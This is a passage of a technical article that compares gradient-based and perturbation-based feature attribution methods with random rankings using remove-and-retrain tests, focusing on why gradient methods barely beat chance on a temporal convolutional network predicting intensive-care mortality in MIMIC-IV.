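# Gradient-based feature attribution compared with random ranking across neural architectures, and its failure on temporal convolutional networks

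## What attribution methods compute and how they are compared with chance

Feature attribution methods are used to explain a single prediction of a trained neural network. They give each input feature a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the output. A doctor might use such scores to find out which measurements contributed to a high predicted risk of death. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which deep-learning software can calculate for almost any network it can train. Perturbation-based methods change a feature and record how the output changes.

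Attribution scores are faithful if they reflect what the network used, not merely what looks plausible to a person. Faithfulness is hard to check because the correct scores are unknown for most real data. A more modest test is whether a method ranks features better than a random order would. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to networks that predict deaths in intensive care. Gradient-based methods beat the random order on three of the four time-series networks and roughly matched it on the fourth, a temporal convolutional network (TCN).

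### A score for every entry

A multivariate time series is a table with one row per variable and one column per time step. Meng and colleagues used the first 24 hours of each intensive-care stay, divided into hourly steps, with 164 variables ranging from laboratory values to age and chronic illnesses. Each patient's table therefore has 24 × 164 = 3,936 entries, and an attribution method gives each entry a score.

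We treat the table as one long list $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ and write $f(x)$ for the network's output and $R_i$ for the score of entry $i$. Many methods return signed scores, which are positive where an entry raised the output. Meng and colleagues ranked entries by the absolute values of their scores, so an entry that strongly lowered the predicted risk ranks as high as one that strongly raised it.

### Gradient-based methods

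Saliency is the plain gradient, usually in absolute value:

$$R_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The plain gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in entry $i$. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) justifies it by a first-order Taylor expansion, because near $x$ the network behaves like a linear model whose coefficients are the derivatives. This approximation holds only near $x$, and the other gradient-based methods all aim to go beyond that single point.

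SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed the method for image classifiers after seeing partial derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that people could not tell apart. Judging by eye, they recommended noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range and found little change beyond 50 samples. The method is also called NoiseTunnel, after its implementation in the software library that *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes. Implementations differ on whether to take absolute values before averaging. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of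 $f$, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which measures change from an uninformative reference input $x'$, such as all zeros.

$$R_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores each input entry by averaging the gradient of the model's output $f$ with respect to that entry along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$, then multiplying by the entry's change in value from $x'$ to $x$. Software approximates this average with a sum over typically 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to the whole change in output, $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

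DeepLIFT also divides up that change, but needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both inputs and compare each unit's activation with its activation on the reference input. Where ordinary backpropagation would multiply by the slope of a nonlinearity $\phi$, their Rescale rule multiplies by the ratio of the two differences:

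$$R_i=(x_i-x_i')\sum_{p\in P_i}\;\prod_{(s,t)\in p}w_{ts}\,\frac{\phi(z_t)-\phi(z_t')}{z_t-z_t'}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of all paths from entry $i$ to the output, $w_{ts}$ is the weight from unit $s$ to unit $t$, and $z_t$ and $z_t'$ are the sums that enter unit $t$ on the real and the reference input.

The last two gradient-based methods borrow from game theory. The Shapley value of a player is the player's average contribution over all orders in which the players could join a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. With $x_S$ for the input that keeps the entries in the set $S$ and has reference values everywhere else, one common version reads

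$$R_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big]$$

The sum runs over $2^{d-1}$ sets, which is hopeless for 3,936 entries, so everyone approximates. GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, draws many reference inputs from a distribution $D$ and one random point on the line from each:

$$R_i=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U[0,1]}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

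In effect it is integrated gradients averaged over many reference inputs; common implementations add a little noise to $x$ as well. DeepLIFT-SHAP does the same averaging with DeepLIFT scores:

$$R_i=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D}\big[R_i^{\text{DeepLIFT}}(x,x')\big]$$

### Perturbation-based methods

Ablation replaces one entry with its reference value and records the change in output, $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i},x_i')$. Occlusion does the same for a block of neighbouring entries at once. Permutation replaces the entry's value with that of another patient in the same batch. Shapley sampling applies the Shapley formula to a few random orders and averages the contributions. Meng and colleagues also tested ArchDetect, which sets every entry to zero, restores a single one, and scores that entry by the square of the change in output divided by the entry's value.

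Gradients are popular partly because they are fast to compute. Ablation needs a separate run of the network for each entry or group of entries, while a single backward pass yields the derivatives for all of them. On one image and one graphics processor, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured 140 seconds for ablation and 42 seconds for integrated gradients, even though the latter used 2,990 points on the line.

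### A worked example

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of the plain gradient with a tiny network of two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2)$$

The output rises with $x_1+x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then saturates and stays at 1. At the input $(1,1)$, a tiny change in either input leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are zero. Saliency therefore gives both inputs a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because a noisy sample has a nonzero gradient only if the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1. Ablation also gives each input a score of zero, because when one is set to 0, the other keeps the output at 1.

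For integrated gradients with reference input $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 as long as $\alpha<\tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards, so

$$R_1=(1-0)\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$$

and $R_2$ is the same by symmetry. The two scores add up to 1, which is $f(1,1)-f(0,0)$, as completeness demands. DeepLIFT agrees. The sum inside the maximum falls from 1 on the reference input to −1 on the real one, the maximum itself falls from 1 to 0, and the ratio of the differences is ½ at the very place where the slope is zero. The exact Shapley value is also ½, because $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. ArchDetect gives each input a 1, since either one alone lifts the output from 0 to 1.

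However, the result depends on the reference input. Meng and colleagues drew each of its coordinates at random between 0 and 1, except for ArchDetect, where they used zeros. In the two-input example, the coordinates sum to more than 1 in half of these random draws. When they do, the whole line from the reference input to $(1,1)$ lies on the plateau, so integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs, as saliency does.

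### How a gradient gets back to the input

All the gradient-based scores depend on the route from the output back to an entry, and here the networks differ.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network: it processes the time steps in order and carries a memory from one to the next. At step $t$ it computes

$$c_t=a_t\odot c_{t-1}+b_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

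where $c_t$ is the memory, $\tilde c_t$ the new content, $h_t$ the hidden state that the next step receives, and $\odot$ multiplication element by element. The gates $a_t$, $b_t$ and $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. They control how much of the old memory stays, how much new content enters, and how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. If the prediction comes from the last hidden state, the derivative for an entry from the first of 24 hours passes through 23 further updates, and it can fade on the way.

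A TCN has no memory that it carries forward. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, define it as a stack of one-dimensional convolutions over time. A filter of size $k$ computes the value at time $s$ as a weighted sum of $k$ values from the layer below:

$$F(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}w_i\,x_{s-d\,i}$$

The convolution is causal because the sum includes only present and past values. To keep every layer as long as the input, the network pads the start of the sequence with $(k-1)d$ zeros, where $d$ is the dilation, the gap between the time steps that the filter combines. These steps are adjacent when $d=1$, while a filter with $d=8$ and $k=3$ combines the values at $s$, $s-8$ and $s-16$.

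Each convolution adds $(k-1)d$ steps to the receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect one output. For a kernel of size 3 and dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8, with one convolution each, the field grows from 1 step to 3, 7, 15 and finally

$$1+2\,(1+2+4+8)=31$$

Bai and colleagues put two convolutions with the same dilation into each block, which gives a receptive field of $1+2\times2\times15=61$. Either figure is more than enough for a 24-hour record. Each block is residual, meaning that it adds its own input $u$ to the result of its convolutions, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+G(u))$. Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $G$ stands for the two convolutions, each followed by its own ReLU. In the backward pass, the derivative therefore splits at every block into one part that skips the convolutions and another that goes through them. A ReLU blocks the derivative at any unit whose input was negative.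 The number of layers between an entry and the output does not grow with the entry's age, which is why Bai and colleagues list stable gradients among the design's advantages. This makes the failure of gradient-based attribution on the TCN unexpected.

The Transformer links all time steps directly. In its attention layers each step $s$ receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the other steps,

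$$h_s=\sum_t A_{st}\,v_t,\qquad A_{st}=\frac{\exp(q_s\cdot k_t/\sqrt m)}{\sum_r\exp(q_s\cdot k_r/\sqrt m)}$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are three learned linear transformations of the vector at step $t$, and $m$ is the length of $q_t$. A derivative can get from any step to any other within one layer, and it does so by two routes: through the vector $v_t$, in proportion to the weight $A_{st}$, and through the weights themselves, which also depend on the input. Attention layers alternate with ordinary layers, and skip connections like those of the TCN run around both.

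In their usual form, all three networks begin with a weighted sum that mixes the variables of a time step. The fourth network in the intensive-care comparison, the IMV-LSTM, is an LSTM that keeps a separate hidden state for each variable.

These structures may well also cause DeepLIFT and integrated gradients to give different attributions. Sarpong and Commey restrict the known equivalence between the two methods, which holds for small differences from the reference input, to networks built from linear layers and monotone nonlinearities, without skip connections or attention. The TCN and the Transformer fall outside that class, as does the LSTM, whose gates multiply one signal by another.

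### The removal test and ROAR

A removal test checks a ranking by masking its top entries. If those entries matter most, masking them should hurt the network's performance more than masking other entries.

The simple version masks the entries and runs the same network again. But the network wasn't trained on masked inputs, so its performance may collapse for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in every image, and their image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

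Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attribution scores for every example in both the training set and the test set, and sort the features of each example by score.
2. Choose a share to remove, say 10 percent, and replace that share of top-ranked features in each example with a fixed uninformative value, the mean.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training set.
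4. Measure its performance on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger shares.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and share of inputs replaced, because results vary between training runs. Meng and colleagues applied the procedure to their 3,936 entries, replacing from 10 to 100 percent of them in steps of 10 percentage points, each with its mean in the training set.

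Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the class. They tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed flat until all 12, or 75 percent of the features, had been removed, and then fell. The features shared a noise term, so a linear model could use the uninformative ones to subtract noise from the informative ones. Masking them probably disrupted this calculation, which a retrained model could do in another way. However, the retrained network is no longer the one that produced the scores, a point critics of ROAR have emphasized.

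Plotting performance against the share of entries removed gives a removal curve, and the area under it summarizes performance in one number. Because the share runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the average performance over all shares, and a lower value means a better ranking. All the curves for one network meet at a share of 1, where every entry has its mean value and the ranking no longer matters. Two curves can therefore be far apart in the middle but differ little in area.

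### Why a random ranking is the control

Performance drops when enough of the input is removed in any order, sooner on data with little redundancy and later on data with a lot, so a falling curve alone doesn't show that a ranking is good. The random ranking goes through the same masking, with the same replacement values, shares of the input removed and retraining, but uses no information about which features matter. Any gap between its curve and a method's curve is therefore due to the order of the features. By this test, a method whose curve doesn't fall below the random curve identifies important features no better than chance. A ranking's curve can also lie above the random curve, as the inverted ranking's did on the artificial data.

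Studies use different controls. Meng and colleagues shuffled all entries. Hooker and colleagues added a second control, a standard edge filter, whose ranking depends on the image but not on the network. A method that only matches the filter may be detecting little more than outlines. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, picked one of the attribution methods at random and shuffled its scores among the entries. Shuffling changes only where the scores fall and keeps their sizes realistic, which matters because the paper's measures of success use those sizes.

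Ismail and colleagues could use such measures because they built their own data. They placed the class signal in chosen entries, the informative features, and so knew which ones a good ranking should put first. Precision is then the share of the top-ranked score that falls on informative features:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top, informative}}R_i}{\sum_{i\in\text{top}}R_i}$$

If scores are assigned to entries at random, the expected precision is exactly $p$, the share of all entries that are informative. Each score in the top group has probability $p$ of falling on an informative entry, so the expected numerator is $p$ times the denominator, however many entries the group holds. In the datasets that Ismail and colleagues made, this share ranged from more than 35 percent down to less than 5 percent. A precision of 0.3 would therefore be below chance in the datasets with the largest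 share and more than six times chance in those with the smallest.

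## Intensive-care mortality prediction: better than random on three networks, not on the TCN

On real patient records, Meng and colleagues could only compare each feature ranking with a random one. Their result for the TCN is based on small differences between areas under removal curves.

### The patients and the networks

The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which at the time covered 50,048 intensive-care patients. Meng and colleagues kept the first stay of every patient aged 15 or over if it lasted between 12 hours and 10 days and had at least 24 hours of measurements. This left 43,005 stays. The networks predicted from the first 24 hours whether the patient would die in hospital. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports 3,188 deaths, or 7.4 percent of stays.

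Of the 164 variables, 122 are measurements and treatments that can change from hour to hour, such as heart rate, blood lactate and doses of norepinephrine. Another 5 describe the person, 4 describe the admission, and 33 are yes-or-no flags for illnesses. Meng and colleagues averaged multiple readings within an hour and filled empty hours with the patient's previous or next reading, so neighbouring entries often hold the same value. If a patient had no readings of a variable, they used the variable's training-set mean. Some studies discard the last six hours before death because those measurements can reveal the outcome. Meng and colleagues considered this unnecessary because 96 percent of the patients who died had measurements going back more than 30 hours before death.

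The training set contained a random 60 percent of the stays, and the validation and test sets contained 20 percent each. The test set should therefore include about 8,600 patients, roughly 640 of whom died.

The study uses two measures of performance, each with its own removal curve. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Here, precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the network flags. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about 0.074, the death rate.

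Meng and colleagues trained five networks. AutoInt, which uses attention to learn interactions between features, was the weakest, with an AUPRC of 0.508 and an AUROC of 0.901. It received 409 summary values per patient, such as the minimum, maximum and mean of each measurement, while the other four networks received the hourly table. Meng and colleagues could not apply the gradient-based methods to AutoInt because it has no gradient for categorical variables. Among the other four, the TCN reached an AUPRC of 0.666 and the LSTM 0.660, so weak prediction does not explain the TCN's poor attributions.

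TCNs remain a serious option for ICU records. Mahmoud, Abdelmoreed and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data*, obtained an AUROC of 0.9595 with a TCN and 0.9566 with a bidirectional LSTM. They chose methods including SHAP, permutation and integrated gradients to explain predictions to clinicians.

### The areas under the removal curves

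The first row of the table shows each network's performance with nothing masked. The other rows show the area under the removal curve, where a lower value means a better ranking.

| | LSTM AUPRC | TCN AUPRC | Transformer AUPRC | IMV-LSTM AUPRC | LSTM AUROC | TCN AUROC | Transformer AUROC | IMV-LSTM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.686 | 0.769 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.955 |
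| Random ranking | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Saliency | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.566 | 0.898 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.884 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.851 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.575 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.542 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.883 |
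| GradientSHAP | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | 0.569 | 0.607 | 0.619 | 0.554 | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.887 |

A method's gap is the random ranking's area minus the method's area, so a positive gap means the method did better than chance. On AUPRC, the best gradient-based method has a gap of 0.024 on the TCN, 0.064 on the LSTM, 0.084 on the Transformer and 0.204 on the IMV-LSTM. The best method is SmoothGrad on the first three networks and integrated gradients on the IMV-LSTM, whose separate hidden states may keep the variables from mixing.

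The contrast holds for all six methods, each of which has its smallest gap on the TCN. The average gap is 0.012 on the TCN, 0.048 on the LSTM, 0.063 on the Transformer and 0.157 on the IMV-LSTM. Even the smallest gap on the LSTM, 0.029 for integrated gradients, is larger than the largest on the TCN.

The difference between the TCN and the other networks is less clear on AUROC. The gaps run from 0 to 0.008 on the TCN, from 0.009 to 0.017 on the LSTM and from 0.009 to 0.019 on the Transformer, so the largest gap on the TCN is only 0.001 below the smallest on the other two. Only the IMV-LSTM has clearly larger gaps, from 0.028 to 0.064. From AUROC alone, a reader would probably conclude that gradients work on the IMV-LSTM and do little on the other three networks.

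The AUROC gaps are small partly because random masking barely lowers these networks' performance. If the TCN's AUROC stayed at 0.928 until 90 percent of the entries were masked and then fell to 0.5 at 100 percent, the area under the curve, with straight lines between the measured points, would be 0.907. The random ranking's actual area is 0.901. For the Transformer, the same calculation gives 0.917, and the random ranking's area is slightly higher at 0.918. After retraining, the Transformer could therefore on average lose up to 90 percent of its entries, chosen at random, with almost no drop in AUROC. A good ranking has to find the few entries whose masking does lower performance.

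### Whether the TCN's gaps exceed the noise

Meng and colleagues write that gradient-based methods "are no better than a random guess on TCN". Taken literally, this does not match their results, in which five of the six methods have a lower (better) area than the random ranking on both AUPRC and AUROC. The exception is DeepLIFT-SHAP, whose area is 0.002 above random on AUPRC and equal to random on AUROC. Meng and colleagues also use the milder phrase "close to random guessing" and cite SmoothGrad as the best gradient-based method, with an AUROC area of 0.896 against 0.901 for the random ranking. Plain saliency did slightly better on AUROC, at 0.893.

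The more charitable reading is that the gaps on the TCN are too small to tell from noise. This is hard to judge because Meng and colleagues report a single area for each combination of ranking and network, with no error bars and no mention of repeated training runs. They call the gaps on the other three networks significant but describe no statistical test. The preprint from the year before contains the same areas and the same sentence about the TCN, so the journal article does not provide a second measurement. Neither version explains the TCN result or specifies the network's depth and filter size, which could help explain it.

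Standard approximations still give a rough estimate of the noise. With about 640 deaths in the test set, the sampling error is about 0.02 for a single AUPRC near 0.6 and about 0.007 for a single AUROC near 0.93. The TCN's best gaps, 0.024 in AUPRC and 0.008 in AUROC, are about that size, whereas the LSTM's best AUPRC gap is about three times as large. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient-based methods because every ranking is tested on the same patients, so an unusual draw of patients shifts all the areas in the same direction and partly cancels out of the gaps.

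The results depend on chance in training as well as on which patients were drawn. Hooker and colleagues averaged over five networks per point to reduce the effect of chance in training. For the TCN alone, twelve rankings at ten shares already require 120 trained networks, and five repeats would have required 600. A separate analysis of fairness suggests that training matters here. In it, Meng and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.937 for the unmasked TCN instead of 0.928, and this difference of 0.009 is larger than any of the AUROC gaps on the TCN. They may have used slightly different patients in that analysis, but this alone would probably have changed the other networks' values too, and those differ by at most 0.003.

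All six gaps also depend on the same random ranking. If its curve were a little high by chance, all six methods would look better than random at once, so the agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019), experts judged the three laboratory results that each method ranked highest for a patient's risk of death. Randomly chosen recent results had a precision of 0.24 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.33). Gradients reached 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39), but the two intervals overlap substantially, so the higher score is not clear evidence that gradients did better than random choice. A version of integrated gradients adapted to changes over time reached 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68), and its interval lies entirely above the random one.

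Meng and colleagues also applied a second measure to the masked data, which they call trustworthiness. With their settings, it is the probability that the network assigns to the true outcome, averaged over the test patients. On the LSTM, the Transformer and the IMV-LSTM, all six gradient-based methods have lower areas than the random ranking, which is better. On the TCN, the random ranking has an area of 0.908, and only integrated gradients has a lower one, at 0.907. GradientSHAP ties with random at 0.908, and the other four methods are worse. SmoothGrad, the best of the six on AUPRC, is the worst on this measure, at 0.916.

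This supports the claim about the TCN, though less than a new experiment would, since the rankings and the test patients are the same. The differences are also tiny. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 7.4 percent would score 0.863, which leaves a narrow range for all the methods. Still, if SmoothGrad's advantage on AUPRC reflected a much better ranking of the TCN's inputs, SmoothGrad would probably not come last here.

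### What the perturbation-based methods add

The perturbation-based methods show that the TCN's inputs can be ranked, at least as far as the removal test can be trusted. The weak gaps on this network therefore don't mean that it spreads its reliance so evenly over redundant entries that no order is much better than any other. The next table gives the perturbation-based methods' areas on AUPRC, with the lowest area of any gradient-based method for comparison.

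| | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.465 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Permutation | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| Ablation | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

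Ablation and ArchDetect beat the random ranking by a wide margin on every network. On the TCN their gaps are 0.126 and 0.159, five to seven times SmoothGrad's. The AUROC results show the same advantage, with areas of 0.824 for ablation and 0.818 for ArchDetect against 0.901 for the random ranking. By this test, the TCN's inputs can therefore be ranked far better than the gradient-based methods rank them.

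The random reference input may have slightly weakened some methods, but it can't be the main reason for the failure on the TCN. The four gradient-based methods that use one are the four weakest on the TCN, but ablation used the same kind and did well. Saliency and SmoothGrad use no reference input and still gained only 0.018 and 0.024.

Shapley sampling, permutation and occlusion perform close to random on all four networks in the table, so perturbing the inputs does not reliably work where taking gradients fails. Every gradient-based method beats these three on the LSTM, the Transformer and the IMV-LSTM. Occlusion and ablation differ only in how many entries they replace at once, so the wide gap between their results raises questions about the test or its settings.

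These three methods also give a rough estimate of the noise. If they are no better than chance, their distances from the random ranking show how far apart two uninformative rankings can be. The largest distance on AUPRC is 0.015, for occlusion on the IMV-LSTM, and the largest on the TCN is 0.011. By this estimate, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT-SHAP are indistinguishable from random on the TCN, or nearly so, while saliency and SmoothGrad probably do slightly better. The estimate is imperfect because the three methods it is based on can also be systematically worse than chance. On AutoInt, their areas are 0.454 to 0.456, against 0.401 for the random ranking.

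ArchDetect's gap on the TCN, 0.159, is the smallest of the four, so even a good ranking has less effect on this network than on the others. Part of the contrast between the networks may therefore be unrelated to gradients. Dividing the best gradient-based gap on each network by ArchDetect's allows for this, and gives 15 percent on the TCN, 26 percent on the LSTM, 30 percent on the Transformer and 71 percent on the IMV-LSTM. The TCN is still last, but the LSTM's lead over it shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to 1.7 and the Transformer's from 3.5 to 2. By this measure, the IMV-LSTM is at least as unusual as the TCN. On the LSTM and the Transformer, gradient-based rankings beat chance, but by less than a third of ArchDetect's gap.

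The IMV-LSTM also produces its own importance scores, as attention weights on variables and time steps. These have an AUPRC area of 0.533, well below the random ranking's 0.669. Three gradient-based methods (integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and SmoothGrad) do better still, with areas from 0.465 to 0.475.

### ArchDetect

The winner of the comparison was not designed to rank single features. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, proposed ArchDetect to find pairs of features that interact, meaning that their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Yan Liu is an author of both papers. For features $i$ and $j$, with $c$ for the values of all other features, the score is

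$$\omega_{ij}(c)=\left(\frac{f(x_i,x_j,c)-f(x_i',x_j,c)-f(x_i,x_j',c)+f(x_i',x_j',c)}{(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')}\right)^2$$

ArchDetect computes this twice, once with the real values in $c$ and once with the reference values, and averages the results. If the features contribute separately, the four outputs cancel and the score is zero. In the saturating example $f=1-\max(0,1-x_1-x_2)$, with real input $(1,1)$ and reference input $(0,0)$, the numerator is $1-1-1+0=-1$ and the score is 1. The two inputs interact because either one makes the other unnecessary.

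Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four artificial functions of 40 variables, in which they knew the interacting pairs. It separated these pairs perfectly from all other pairs on all four functions. The competing methods were close to guessing on three of them, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.48 to 0.56, but those three contained just the kind of interaction that ArchDetect's two settings of $c$ expose. The experiment also did not test scores for single features. Tsang and colleagues measure the contribution of a feature or group of features with a companion formula, ArchAttribute, which inserts the real values into the reference input and records the change in output without dividing by anything.

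Checking all pairs of 3,936 entries would mean more than 7.7 million scores per patient. Meng and colleagues reduced the formula to single entries and kept only the setting in which all other entries are at the reference value of zero. If $x_{\{i\}}$ is the input with entry $i$ in place and zeros everywhere else, their score is

$$R_i=\left(\frac{f(x_{\{i\}})-f(0)}{x_i}\right)^2$$

The square doesn't affect the ranking, so ArchDetect ranks entries by a slope, the change in output per unit of change in the entry. As $x_i$ gets smaller, this slope approaches the ordinary derivative at the all-zero input. ArchDetect is therefore closer to saliency than the label "perturbation-based" suggests. Unlike saliency, it measures the slope around an empty record instead of the patient's own, and it takes a full step from zero to the actual value instead of an infinitely small one. The study doesn't separate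 the effects of these two differences. However, ablation also takes a full step but starts from the patient's own record, and its good result on the TCN suggests that the size of the step matters at least as much as where it starts.

Because of the common starting point, when the output responds roughly linearly to a single entry, the slope is the same for every patient, whatever the entry's value. ArchDetect may then rank the entries in much the same order for everyone. If so, masking removes the same entries from all records, and the retrained network cannot learn from any patient what those entries meant. Masks that differ between patients are likely to do less damage. Some of ArchDetect's lead could therefore come from masking the same entries for everyone rather than from explaining individual predictions better.

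Meng and colleagues support ArchDetect with two further observations, the first being that it picks similar variables on different networks. For each network, they averaged the ranks over patients and listed the 50 most important of the 164 variables. The lists for any two of the four sequence networks share at least 44 variables. They take this as a sign of correctness, arguing that the true set of important features is unique. That argument holds for what predicts death, but attribution is supposed to show what a given network used, and two networks can use different variables and predict equally well. A method that could not detect differences between networks would produce the same agreement.

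The lists also overlap with medical knowledge. Six established illness-severity scores use 37 of the variables, and 26 of these appear on at least one network's list. The lists together contain 65 variables, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 15. This overlap supports the plausibility of the ranking but does not show that it is faithful. The lists also rank variables rather than entries, so they do not show whether ArchDetect picks the right hours. Timing can be a separate source of error. In the critical-care models of *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), gradient and SHAP-based methods tended to score the current time step highest and give too little weight to earlier ones.

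Some of the variables on the lists are hard to defend. The preprint's appendix shows that 27 of the 33 illness flags apply to fewer than 1 percent of the patients. The flag for depression applies to none of the 43,005, so it cannot help predict who dies, yet it is among ArchDetect's top 50 for AutoInt. This may be because the formula divides zero by zero whenever an entry is zero, and Meng and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. The TCN's list includes congestive heart failure, with 568 patients, and metastatic cancer, with 398, but not creatinine or lactate, two standard laboratory signs of failing organs that are both on the IMV-LSTM's list. Meng and colleagues conclude that the less accurate networks overestimate some illnesses and underestimate laboratory values, but errors in the scores would produce the same pattern.

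Rare flags can mislead gradients too. If an input is always zero during training, the data never change its weight, so the derivative for that input still depends on the weight's random initial value. Saliency can therefore rank an empty variable highly. Since all four sequence networks received the same flags, this does not explain why the TCN did worst. However, the rare flags do mean that every method had some useless entries to rank low, and that ArchDetect's area of 0.446 on the TCN is probably not the lowest a ranking could reach.

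## Synthetic time series with known informative features

On the synthetic data of Ismail and colleagues, gradient-based methods rank the informative features better than chance for the TCN and worse than chance for the LSTM. This is the reverse of the result in the intensive-care study.

### Seventy datasets

Each example is a table of 50 variables by 50 time steps and belongs to one of two classes. Ismail and colleagues filled each table with noise, then shifted a block of entries, the informative features, up by 1 in the positive class and down by 1 in the negative class. They varied the block's size and shape, and whether its position was fixed or changed between examples. In two "positional" designs, the class depends on the block's position instead of the direction of the shift.

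Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, reused the ten designs, with 1,000 training and 100 test examples each, and listed their dimensions:

| Design | Informative time steps | Informative variables in each | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle box, fixed or moving | 30 | 30 | 36% |
| Small middle box, fixed or moving | 15 | 15 | 9% |
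| Rare time, fixed or moving | 6 | 40 | 9.6% |
| Rare feature, fixed or moving | 40 | 6 | 9.6% |
| Positional time, positional feature | 20 | 20 | 16% |

In 2020 the group reported that the informative share in the rare designs was below 5 percent, which doesn't fit these dimensions, so the calculations below use the 2021 figures.

The noise comes from seven processes, which makes 70 datasets. The simplest is Gaussian noise, independent from step to step. Two processes oscillate, one as a regular sine wave and the other with varying amplitude and frequency. In three autoregressive processes, each value depends on earlier ones, as in $X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$. The last is a mixture of Gaussian processes. The 50 variables are always independent of each other. Ismail and colleagues also included MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by treating one axis of the 28-by-28 images as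 time.

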